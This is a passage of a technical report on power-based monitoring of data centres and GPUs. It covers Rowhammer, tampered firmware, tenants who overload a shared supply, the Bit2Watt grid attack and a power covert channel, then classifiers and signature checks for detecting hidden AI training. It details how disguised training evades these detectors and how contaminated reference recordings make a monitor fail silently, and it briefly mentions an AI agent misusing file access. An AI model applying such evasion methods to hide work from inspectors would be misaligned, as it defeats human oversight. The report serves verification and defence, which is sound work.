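The L40S recordings give a first indication that Rowhammer on a GPU may be visible in its power consumption. The GPU reported full utilisation during both the attack and a training-like job, but it drew only 237 watts during the attack, compared with 349 watts during the job, because the attack spends much of its time waiting for memory. Legitimate programs that mostly move data may look similar, so a detector can't treat 237 watts at full utilisation as proof of an attack. Each program ran alone on the GPU,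 so the recordings don't show whether the difference would remain when several customers share one.

### Altered hardware and firmware

An attacker may tamper with equipment before it reaches a data centre. A supplier, for example, could hide malicious code in the firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath a device's operating system. Ordinary security programs may not detect this code, but it still uses electricity when it runs.

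In *Guarding the Gatekeepers*, Chen, Guo and colleagues propose plug-in voltage sensors that would let cloud providers look for such code and for malicious tenants. When a processor suddenly draws more current, its supply voltage dips slightly, and the dip reaches other devices on the same supply. The sensor contains a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches on and off by itself. The loop switches faster at higher voltages, so counting its cycles measures the voltage. A separate processor collects the counts, and a neural network trained on labelled examples uses them to predict which program was running.

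The researchers built the sensor on a programmable chip and used it to monitor five test programs running on the same chip. They also used it to monitor two programs on a desktop computer, with the sensor board either inside or outside the case. Accuracy was 92 per cent on the chip and 94 per cent for the computer with the board inside, but fell to 88 per cent when the network had to distinguish all nine cases. In a second experiment, the sensor monitored a very simple processor running 18 small programs. The network identified the right program more than 75 per cent of the time on average, and between 65 and 99 per cent of the time for individual programs.

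Random guessing among 18 programs would be right less than 6 per cent of the time, so the voltage carries information about the code. But the experiments only distinguished known, harmless programs from one another. They included no altered firmware and no GPU server, so they did not test the proposal's main purpose. The voltage also fluctuates more in a server with several large GPUs, which could hide the small amount of work done by a piece of firmware.

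Hardware altered before delivery is harder for a signature check to detect. If an operator records the normal behaviour of a server that already contains a malicious component, the detector learns that component's activity as normal. Comparing many servers from different shipments would help if only some of them were altered, but it would not reveal a component that stays dormant until it receives a signal, because until then it does not change power consumption.

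### Tenants who overload a shared supply

An attacker can also use computing to overload a data centre's power supply. Data centre landlords commonly sell more power capacity than they can deliver at once, because tenants rarely all reach their peaks together. Suppose a building can supply 1,000 kilowatts and the landlord has sold 1,200. One tenant has paid for 200 kilowatts but normally uses 50, while the others use 900 between them. If that tenant suddenly draws its full 200 kilowatts, the building needs 1,100 and protective switches may cut the power.

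The tenant has not exceeded its contract, so its own meter shows no violation. The landlord needs a meter on the shared supply to detect the overload, and records of each tenant's past consumption to identify who repeatedly peaks at the worst moment. Since 2017, Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and colleagues have studied tenants who do this deliberately. They found that such an attacker could estimate its neighbours' consumption from physical side channels such as waste heat.

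SCALE, developed in 2019, detects overloads that start in the data centre's own software. According to its designers, an attacker who takes over power management in the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers, could raise a data centre's power consumption by more than 70 per cent with little effect on customers' service. SCALE uses machine learning to recognise abnormal consumption, and it classified 99 per cent of cases correctly with a false-alarm rate of at most 3.8 per cent. It would need power readings that don't pass through the compromised hypervisor.

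Detection also has to be fast. *Bit2Watt* calculates that a standard protective relay cuts the supply about two seconds after the current doubles. A meter that logs a reading every few seconds might record such an overload only after the servers have lost power. Automatic power limits are therefore a better defence against severe overloads than an alarm that a person has to read, although the meter's records can still help identify the tenant responsible.

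### Bit2Watt and loads that disturb the grid

A tenant might also cause harm by making its power consumption fluctuate rapidly, even if it never draws too much power. *Bit2Watt*, a paper by three researchers at Zhejiang University, describes an attack of this kind by a paying customer who runs ordinary GPU jobs and doesn't break into anything. CHES 2026, a hardware-security conference, accepted the paper, according to The Hacker News' *New Bit2Watt Attack Could Let Cloud Tenants Disrupt Power Grids* (2026).

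The danger depends on the grid. In a traditional power station, the inertia of heavy rotating generators resists sudden changes. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, electronic converters that have little or no inertia and whose control systems can amplify some fluctuations instead of damping them. GPU servers add to the problem because their power supplies hold power consumption nearly constant. When the voltage falls, they draw more current, which can pull the voltage down further. The researchers confirmed this on a cluster of about 100 GPUs, where voltage steps of more than 10 per cent changed power consumption by only about 1 per cent.

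They then simulated a one-megawatt local grid in which GPUs made up about a quarter of the load. With 90 per cent of the supply coming through inverters, manipulating 1,000 GPUs raised the current's harmonic distortion to 46.8 per cent. This measures how far the current departs from the smooth wave that electrical equipment is designed for, and the guideline the researchers cite is 13 per cent. The damping ratio, which is positive when disturbances die away and negative when they grow, fell from 0.46 with 200 manipulated GPUs to −0.27 with 1,000. Overheating or automatic protection could then shut the servers down.

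The simulation assumes that all the GPUs act in perfect unison, which the researchers call a worst case. Small timing differences would weaken the effect, although an attacker could partly compensate by using more GPUs. The simulated grid also seems to have been in poor condition before the attack. According to the paper, the attack made the distortion roughly 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, which implies that it was above the 13 per cent guideline from the start. The attack still produced a distortion of 19.6 per cent when only 10 per cent of the supply came through inverters. However, 1,000 GPUs would have little effect on a grid much larger than one megawatt.

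The most alarming result also comes from a simulation. In a model of the European transmission network, a disturbance affecting 2 per cent of the load led to a chain of failures that cut off about 81 per cent of the load. Europe consumes hundreds of gigawatts, so 2 per cent is several times the power of the newest AI clusters. The result shows how failures might spread after a very large disturbance, but it does not show that a single customer could cause one.

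The physical test was much smaller. The researchers connected six GPUs and some household appliances to a laboratory grid with a total load of about eight kilowatts, 40 per cent of it supplied by simulated solar panels. The attack distorted the current entering the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and increased the voltage ripple inside it from 0.45 to 2.82 per cent, which is above the recommended limit. The attack therefore disturbed real equipment, but it caused blackouts only in simulations. CyberInsider likewise describes the work as mainly a proof of concept, not an attack seen in real use.

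#### Which meters could register it

Most meters already installed in data centres are poorly suited to this attack. In the researchers' comparison, Nvidia's management software gave about 450 readings a second, the server's management controller 1,000 and the rack's power distribution unit one. Much of the distinctive pattern is at frequencies above these meters' Nyquist limits, and many of the meters also average their readings. The pattern was clearest in the GPU's telemetry and smoother at the server and the rack.

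To test whether software could still detect the attack, the researchers trained a simple classifier on four sets of measurements. The first contained only ordinary power readings, the second added general information about GPU activity, and the third added detailed data about the running programs. The fourth came from electromagnetic sensors near the power line and the voltage regulator. Ordinary telemetry gave limited results, especially when the harmful load was part of a normal AI training job, while the dedicated physical sensors did substantially better. No specialised detector for the attack existed for comparison, and a better classifier could probably achieve more with the same data.

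A fast current probe on each GPU's supply cable could measure the pattern directly, but few data centres have one. The server's power supply absorbs most of the rapid fluctuation, and the UPS turns part of the rest into slower distortion, which a power-quality analyser at the UPS input can measure. From this measurement, the operator could see that something was wrong with the current but not which tenant was responsible. To identify the tenant, the operator would have to compare the times of the distortion with the job schedule, or move suspicious jobs and see whether the distortion moved with them.

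*Bit2Watt* proposes countermeasures from both computing and electrical engineering. Operators can look for unusual GPU activity and suspiciously synchronised jobs, and check that nobody has altered training programs or the scheduler. Batteries, supercapacitors and filters can absorb power fluctuations before they reach the grid. This equipment is the more dependable defence because it protects the grid even when detection fails, but it also smooths the signal that a meter farther upstream would use to trace the source. *Bit2Watt* leaves a design that coordinates both kinds of defence to future work.

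### What power monitoring is poorly placed to see

All these attacks make the machines do something electrically unusual, but copying a model's parameters may not. The files are on storage servers as well as in GPU memory, so a thief can copy them from storage without using a GPU. Disks and network equipment consume some extra power during the transfer, but they do the same when the operator makes a backup or moves a model to another server.

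The L40S recordings include a rare direct measurement of simulated data theft from a GPU. During the theft, the GPU drew 33.6 watts, compared with 44.6 watts when idle, so a detector that flags extra power would have missed it. A detector that flags unusually low power would have trouble too, since Kimpson and colleagues found that the idle power of an A100 varied by 33 watts depending on how recently it had been in use. The theft was recognisable from the combination of low power and traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server, which averaged 603 kilobytes a second.

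That rate is slow for a server, and copying a terabyte would take about 19 days. A patient thief might accept the delay, and a faster copy could still resemble the normal loading and saving of models. Records of how much data leaves the building and where it goes are much better evidence of theft than the chips' power consumption.

Power monitoring is similarly weak at detecting an intruder who uses a model for its normal purpose. If someone with a stolen password sends questions to a model, the GPUs process them just as they process questions from paying customers. If an AI agent misuses its access to a company's files, the GPUs running it still perform inference, and the harmful step may be one short command on another computer.

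A program can also leak small secrets by varying a GPU's power consumption. In another *Bit2Watt* experiment, a program sent a 50-bit test message this way, and a nearby antenna received it without error. At the program's rate of 100 bits a second, a terabyte of parameters would take about 2,500 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds. With the right key, a thief could decrypt a copy of the parameters obtained elsewhere.

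## Recognising undeclared work from a GPU's supply current

Most of the detectors described so far help an operator find intruders. An inspector checking the operator mainly wants to know whether a GPU is secretly being used to train a model, since many proposed agreements would limit large training runs or require operators to register them, but would not regulate inference.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, describe two designs for such a detector: a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training and of other work, and a signature check.

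Scher and Thiergart expected a classifier on its own to be easy to fool, because a state could accept 20 per cent slower training to make it look like inference. They were more hopeful about a signature check that starts with a short period of access. An inspector reads the operator's code, confirms that the chips are running permitted work and records their power draw at the same time. Afterwards the inspector monitors only the power draw, and asks to see the code again if the draw no longer matches the recording.

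Neither design had much evidence behind it when they wrote. In 2026, researchers tested both on data-centre GPUs.

### A classifier for on-chip telemetry

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, recorded once a second: power, temperature, memory in use, two measures of utilisation, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Collecting them does not noticeably slow the job. Another method, which reads detailed performance counters, adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, too much for continuous use.

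The researchers collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre accelerator. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which they had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a recording through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether its average power exceeds a certain value. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, and combining their answers cancels many of these out. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees. They cut each recording into short windows of a fixed length and calculated 166 features (numerical descriptions) of each one.

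Many of these features describe how the readings change over time, because the average level of activity isn't enough to tell training from other work. In 101 of the 286 settings tested for non-training jobs on an H100, the ratio of arithmetic to data moved fell within the range typical of training.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. At one decision every 30 seconds, that second rate would produce between three and four false alarms an hour on a GPU that does no training. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more training.

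The classifier also worked on GPU models missing from its training data. When the researchers left out one GPU model at a time, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 per cent. But when they trained the classifier on a single consumer card and tested it on data-centre GPUs, accuracy often fell below 50 per cent, so an inspector would need training recordings from a range of hardware.

#### How well it coped with disguises

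Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and defence. In each round they wrote new programs to disguise training, measured how often these got past the existing classifier, and then retrained it with the new examples. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Its results on new disguises varied widely. In the first round, before it had learned from any disguised training, it caught between 6 and 96 per cent of the disguised work. In the second round, one disguise escaped it completely.

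The fairest test is to train the classifier on every kind of disguise except one, then check whether it recognises that one. It detected 95.2 per cent of disguised jobs on average when the disguises came from someone without access to the classifier. The average was 92.2 per cent when the test also included disguises built with full knowledge of an earlier version. For the hardest kind, it was only 42.6 per cent. Jobs spread over several GPUs in one server were easier to recognise, at 99.6 per cent or more, probably because GPUs exchange data in a distinctive pattern during training.

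Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favours the defender. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much as inference on the same number. An operator can spread this work out but cannot avoid it. However, the telemetry doesn't show how many tokens the GPU has processed, and a GPU that trains on one million tokens does about as much arithmetic as one that reads three million tokens of users' prompts. To distinguish training from inference by energy use, an inspector must therefore also know how much work the GPU has done for its users.

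They also expect disguises to be too expensive for the largest training runs, but leave it to later work to measure how much the strongest ones slow training down.

#### Who can trust the readings

A cloud company can trust its own telemetry, so it could use this classifier now to find tenants who hide training.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings used for outside verification. They list what would make this true: a tamper-proof way of reading the GPU's counters, a digital signature on the data sent to the inspector, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. They see building these into hardware as the next problem to solve. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) avoids the manufacturer's telemetry. It instead uses the timing of cryptographic puzzles and the behaviour of the GPU's memory to judge whether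 a large job is running, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

One of Rahman and Tajdari's experiments supports the case for an external meter. They plugged a desktop computer into a cheap smart plug and measured its total power draw during 49 runs. In ordinary jobs, the total rose almost watt for watt with the power the GPU reported. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts in some of the disguised ones. The plug's readings included this extra power, which the GPU's telemetry could not show.

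External meters also tend to be more accurate. Kimpson and colleagues note that Nvidia's documentation gives a 5 per cent margin of error for the GPU's own power readings only for two much older generations. But external meters need dedicated equipment and are hard to install across a large cluster, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026).

### A classifier for supply current

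Gargiulo and Kulp replaced the nine telemetry readings with a single measurement that the operator cannot edit, the current in one H200's supply cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at about 10 million samples a second. Of these, 680 cover 17 openly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. Each model has ten recordings of inference and thirty of training, in three common configurations. The other 250 cover 25 workloads unrelated to AI models, such as sorting numbers, multiplying matrices and leaving the GPU idle.

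The researchers reduced each recording to 30 features. Of these, 22 describe its frequencies, including the share of the signal's power in each of 14 frequency bands. The other eight describe how the signal's strength rises and falls, including how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the signal's absolute strength, so a probe that always reads 10 per cent too high gives the same result as an accurate one.

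The classifier has two stages. A random forest first classifies the workload as AI or not AI. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. If a recording has a strong signal that repeats about once a second, with a short, quiet dip in each cycle, the first forest would probably classify it as AI because of its frequencies, and the second as training because the dip looks like an optimizer update, which inference lacks.

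The result was correct for 97 per cent of the recordings. In this test, the classifier had never seen the language model that was running. More than half of the recordings are of training, so a detector that always answered "training" would be right 55 per cent of the time. To check that the large class wasn't hiding poor results in the small ones, Gargiulo and Kulp also calculated the F1 score of each class,

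F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of the class that the detector finds and P is the share of its answers for that class that are correct. The average over training, inference and non-AI work was 0.955, and a perfect detector would score 1.

They then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The detection rates in the table are ranges across the 17 models. For four of the models, the researchers also report how much slower the disguised training was than ordinary training of the same model.

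| Disguise | Caught by a classifier that knows no disguises | Caught by a classifier that knows the other three | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

A 69 per cent loss makes a training run take more than three times as long. This loss is far above the 20 per cent that Scher and Thiergart had in mind, although a government with spare chips and time might accept it. Disguise A also shows that a disguise can slow training greatly and still be useless.

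Disguise D was hard to catch because the features describe the whole five seconds, and a short event barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single optimizer update. It calculates the depth of the deepest dip,

depth = 1 − m / M

where m is the lowest average strength of the signal over any 20 milliseconds and M is its median strength over the whole recording. A flat signal gives a depth near zero, and a signal that briefly falls to a third of its usual strength gives 0.67. The dip must also have mostly low frequencies, which distinguishes an update from a GPU that has merely paused. With this rule, the classifier that knew the other three disguises caught disguise D in 98 to 100 per cent of recordings.

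The researchers calibrated the rule to raise no false alarms on one set of recordings, but it raised some on recordings they had held back. They also devised the rule after seeing disguise D succeed. The improvement shows that the current contains evidence of the hidden update, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work against an untried disguise.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their fast probe allows detection from much shorter recordings than telemetry does and makes the hardest disguise more difficult. The advantage in recording length is doubtful for ordinary work, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with five-second windows (98.15 per cent) as with longer ones. The two teams also used different GPUs and different versions of the hardest disguise, so their detection rates for that disguise aren't directly comparable.

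### A detector that learns only declared work

Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne built a detector that needs no examples of training. His paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, appears to report the first test of a signature check on an off-chip signal. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using the same type of probe as Gargiulo and Kulp but taking about 200,000 samples a second. The recordings include long continuous stretches, so the detector could run as a monitor for hours, as it would have to in an inspection.

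The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The experiment's declaration allowed three workloads: reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. Everything else counted as undeclared, including training, five kinds of disguised training and computing unrelated to AI. The monitor uses four steps to decide from the current whether to raise an alarm.

Every second, the monitor calculates 25 features from the latest five seconds of current, so each window overlaps the next by four seconds. Kimpson adapted these features from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

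**Score.** An isolation forest measures how unusual the window is. Each of its 500 trees divides the recordings of declared work by random cuts, for example "repeats more often than 1.3 times a second", until most recordings stand alone. A typical window has many near neighbours, so it takes many cuts to separate it from them. An unusual window is soon on its own. The standard formula for the score is

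s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the window and c is the number that would be normal for a data set of that size. A window that needs the normal number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many scores 0.71.

The monitor flags a window if its score exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.629. To set the threshold, Kimpson scored 340 windows of declared work from a separate day, half of token generation and half of idling, and chose the value that 95 per cent of them stayed below.

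An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five consecutive windows below it. Because the windows overlap, three flagged windows are not three independent pieces of evidence, but the rule does prevent isolated errors from triggering an alarm.

#### What the monitor caught

Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes, inside declared inference on a test day. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. The median delay between the start of training and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, close to the minimum for a rule that needs three flagged windows.

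An alarm was already active when 47 of the 188 episodes began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes in the same recordings, but measured the delay only for episodes that set off a new alarm. All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise. The evidence for the other kinds comes from separate windows, and the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of these in every group.

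The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is limited evidence of its reliability, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The GPU generated tokens for only 28.5 minutes, without any false alarms, and the test day included no declared prompt reading.

Half an hour without a false alarm is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If false alarms occur at random, at an average of λ an hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). With T = 0.475, this probability falls to 5 per cent when λ is 6.3, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour on a GPU that is serving users. An inspector would want to test the monitor on many days of busy, declared work before relying on it, especially since false alarms add up across thousands of GPUs.

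The result does not depend on the exact settings. Kimpson varied the share of calibration windows above the threshold, originally 5 per cent, between 1 and 10 per cent, and separately tried alarm rules ranging from two out of three windows to five out of five. In every test, the monitor detected all 188 episodes and raised at most two false alarms during token generation and at most four while the GPU was idle.

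However, the margin between declared and undeclared work was narrow. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. The disguised run closest to declared work had a minimum score of 0.658. Kimpson estimated how much the threshold might vary with different calibration recordings, and the upper end of that range was 0.641, only 0.017 below the disguised run's minimum. A slightly better disguise, or a slightly more varied set of declared workloads, could close the gap.

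### Loud and silent failure

A signature check can be no better than its recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. The isolation forest learns from one part of the reference, and the other part sets the threshold. Kimpson changed each part to see how the monitor would fail.

If the inspectors forget to record an idle GPU, and both parts of the recording contain only token generation, the monitor treats idling as undeclared work. In Kimpson's test, it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. It also flagged every window of prompt reading, which was missing from the recording too. Such a monitor is useless, because inspectors can't learn anything new from an alarm that never stops. But they see at once that something is wrong and can make a better recording.

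The monitor can fail if the forest learns only from token generation but the recordings that set the threshold include an idle GPU. Idling is very unlike the forest's training data, so it gets high scores. The threshold must stay above the scores of 95 per cent of the calibration windows, so it rises to 0.786, which is higher than the scores of hidden training. In the test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Inspectors would see no alarms and could not distinguish this monitor from a working one that had found nothing. This can happen without dishonesty if the recordings used to train the forest don't match those used to set the threshold.

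A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training a model while the inspectors record what they believe is declared work. When Kimpson added windows of ordinary training to the 340 that set the threshold, 18 were enough to stop the monitor from detecting the best-disguised run at all. Those 18 windows cover 90 seconds of current and make up just over 5 per cent of the enlarged set. Because the threshold is set so that 5 per cent of the windows score above it, adding them places it among the scores of the training windows.

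If the recordings from which the forest learns contain training, the forest also treats training as normal and gives it low scores. When 50 of the forest's 730 windows, or about four minutes of current, contained training, the monitor no longer flagged a later run that adjusted all of a model's parameters. It still flagged every window of a lighter kind of training that changes only a few parameters. The monitor missed the best-disguised run entirely only when training made up 60 per cent of the forest's windows.

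### Witnessed recordings and test runs

The obvious remedy is for inspectors to control the recording. They would decide when it takes place, check the code the GPU is running and make sure nothing else runs beside it. This requires the access that operators most want to refuse, because the code reveals how their models work. Scher and Thiergart suggest neutral inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with home. They also warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code running on the GPU.

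One visit to record a reference wouldn't be enough. Kimpson built a small reference from four minutes of token generation on one day, and it flagged 29 per cent of the token generation recorded on other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. A reference that spanned several days was much more stable. Operators also change their models and software often, and each major change would require another witnessed recording.

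*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the reference recordings on the inspector's own hardware. The operator then can't contaminate them, but the inspector's and operator's machines have to produce similar enough signals, and nobody has tested whether they do. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when checking a warhead against a template, which is a warhead already accepted as genuine. The hard part is proving that the template is authentic.

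Inspectors can also test the monitor after installing it by running a known training job on the GPU and checking that the alarm goes off. Kimpson calls this a positive control. The working monitor flagged 100 per cent of ordinary training, while the one with the mismatched reference flagged 0.17 per cent, so one short test would have exposed that silent failure.

Testing the monitor with ordinary training does not expose every failure. When the 18 contaminated windows caused the monitor to miss the best-disguised run, it still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of ordinary training and would have passed the test. Ordinary training looks very different from declared work, so it stays above a threshold that has risen too far. A useful test job has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training might. The inspectors therefore need examples of disguised training to test the detector,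 even though it doesn't learn from them, and they can't test for a disguise they haven't thought of.

### Both designs on the same recordings

Kimpson also ran classifiers on the H200 recordings. The table compares five detectors on the disguised run that came closest to declared work and on two kinds of declared inference.

| Detector | What it learned from | Closest disguised run caught | Token generation wrongly flagged | Prompt reading wrongly flagged |
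|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Declared work on the monitored GPU | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier fitted on the monitored GPU | Declared work, non-AI work, training and other disguises | 100% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Copy of Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 300 new recordings without disguises | 0.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's data, ordinary work | Their 930 recordings | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
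| Gargiulo and Kulp's data, with disguises | All 1,610 of their recordings | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The classifier fitted on the monitored GPU performed nearly as well as the signature check. Both detected all 188 hidden episodes, but the classifier raised three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of token generation, while the signature check raised none. With so little data, the difference could be chance. The classifier's threshold was also fragile, because almost all the declared windows used for calibration scored exactly zero, which set the threshold to zero. A window that looked like AI therefore counted as training if just one of the 500 trees classified it as training.

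The three detectors fitted to other recordings either missed the disguised run or flagged all prompt reading as training. An inspector could not have predicted from the detectors' own test results which error to expect. The measurements may be part of the problem. Kimpson had to reduce Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to a lower sampling rate, and a classifier built from them reached 91 per cent accuracy on their own data rather than 97 per cent. But an inspector would face similar differences between laboratory equipment and a real site.

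These results show that a signature check and a good classifier both need recordings of the declared work on the monitored GPU. They don't show that the signature check detects more. The signature check needs only those recordings to learn from, while the best classifier in this comparison also needs someone to run training on that GPU. A signature check may also be harder to evade, because hidden training would have to look like a particular declared job rather than like anything other than training.

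*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a detector that learned only from the on-chip power readings of a GPU training Llama language models. The detector rated the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar, and inference as less similar. But it also rated the training of an image-recognition network as dissimilar. Such a detector can confirm that a declared language-model training run looks genuine, but it is less suited to finding hidden training, because training an unfamiliar kind of model might not set it off.

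### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check means only that the GPU's work is not as declared, whereas an alarm from a classifier means that the work looks like training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that performed the computations of training but discarded each update, so that no model was trained. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI work all score within the same narrow range.

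An alarm is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. The operator may have installed new software, run a maintenance test or started a new service without updating the declaration. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The investigation needs other evidence, so an inspector could ask the operator for an explanation and use a classifier to check whether the flagged recording resembles training. Baker and colleagues describe a stronger check, in which a trusted computer repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared job. For inference, it reruns a sample of the users' prompts and compares the answers. For training, it starts from one saved copy of the model and checks that the declared data and code produce the next one. A match shows that the declared job could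 have produced these results, but not that it was the only job on the GPU. To rule out a second job, the inspector also has to account for the GPU's remaining capacity.

### One GPU, small models and an opponent who doesn't adapt

The supply-current measurements come from a single type of GPU, the H200 NVL. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that the differences between training and inference also appear in other Nvidia models, but they used on-chip telemetry and tested no chips from other manufacturers. Nobody has tested a current probe that covers several GPUs at once. Kimpson's probe also did not measure the current that reaches the GPU through its slot on the circuit board.

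Kimpson's equipment also had no anti-aliasing filter. This made little difference while the GPU was training, but when it was idle, false low-frequency signals may have been up to 13 times as strong as the real ones. Idle recordings help to set the threshold, so a better instrument might raise or lower it.

The models tested were small. Kimpson's had 168 million parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp's largest had 21 billion. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, but on no more than eight GPUs in one server. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, and the regular exchange of data between them could make training easier to recognise. Kimpson and colleagues have studied detection from the power of a whole facility, but so far only in simulation.

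Kimpson chose the disguises beforehand rather than adapting them to the signature check, and did not use the kind that worked best against the two classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari gave the attacker full access to their classifier, and some of the resulting disguises evaded it up to 94 per cent of the time before the pair retrained it. A state that wanted to hide a training run could build its own copy of the monitor, record its own GPUs and adjust the disguise until the score stayed below the threshold.

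The declared work was also unusually simple, with one model doing three things. A commercial operator may serve dozens of models, with prompts of many lengths and a load that changes by the hour, and the reference has to include each workload. Adding workloads means more kinds of current count as normal, which may make it easier for hidden training to resemble one of them. Kimpson did not test how quickly this happens or how much the extra recordings would cost.

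## What a meter on the whole building can and cannot establish

A probe on a supply cable covers a single GPU, and a large site has tens of thousands of GPUs. An inspector could instead put one meter on the cables that feed the whole building. That would be far less intrusive, but the readings would be slower and would combine the power of every machine. The meter could still show whether a large training run is under way, but it would be much less useful for working out how much computing the site has done or for finding an undeclared AI data centre.

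### Is a large training run under way?

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues search a building's total power draw for the rhythm of a training run, which repeats roughly once a second as the GPUs pause together to exchange results. All their power traces are simulated. In their scenario, the operator knows how the detector works but cannot tamper with the meter.

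The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts. Every training step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run, sometimes for hours. Temperature alone can change the speed by 1 or 2 per cent over a day. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency stops detecting the run when the peak moves. The researchers therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method from passive sonar that physicists also use to search for gravitational waves.

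#### How the tracker works

The tracker examines five minutes of readings at a time.

1. It cuts the readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds. Each frame overlaps the next by half, so a new one starts every eight seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. They are one-sixteenth of a hertz apart, which is about the smallest difference that a 16-second frame can resolve.
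3. It compares each frequency with the rest of its frame by calculating L = ln(S/M), where S is the strength at that frequency and M is the median strength in the frame. L is 0 for a typical frequency and about 3 for one that is 20 times as strong. Slow changes in the building's total consumption cancel out.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of a path is

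V = (ΣL − J) / 36

where ΣL is the sum of L along the path and J is the total number of frequency steps the path moves. Without this penalty, the path could simply jump to whichever frequency was strongest in each frame.

5. It raises an alarm if the best score exceeds a fixed threshold.

If the training rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median in every frame and its frequency moves by 12 steps in total, a path that follows it scores (36 × 3 − 12)/36, or about 2.7. Inference also produces strong frequencies by chance, but they are scattered, so a path connecting them has to move many steps, which lowers its score. In one simulated example, the best path through an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

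The number of possible paths has 50 digits, so no computer could check them one by one. The Viterbi algorithm processes the frames in order. For each frequency in the new frame, it keeps the best path that ends there and discards the others, so it never stores more than 23 paths. Discarding the others is safe because the best way to reach a frequency doesn't depend on where the path goes next. After the last frame, the best of the 23 is the best path overall.

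#### An operator who does not hide

In the simulated training traces, one large run had 90 per cent of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the comparison traces, inference replaced the large run but the small jobs remained. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the comparison traces triggered an alarm.

The tracker detected every large run when the typical drift was 0.4 hertz or less, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 hertz. A test for a fixed peak caught 98 per cent of runs that didn't drift, but only 59 per cent when the drift was 0.1 hertz. The tracker's false-alarm rate of one per cent of five-minute windows amounts to almost three false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to combine many windows before acting.

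A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the tracker caught only 33 per cent of runs. Two readings are enough only because of aliasing, which makes rhythms above 1 hertz appear as slower ones that the tracker can still find. A meter that filters out these false signals would need about 3.4 readings a second.

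The meters in Meta's racks, which average over a full second, would be too slow. Phasor measurement units, which grid companies already use to study disturbances, are fast enough. They take 30 or 60 readings a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026).

#### What hiding costs

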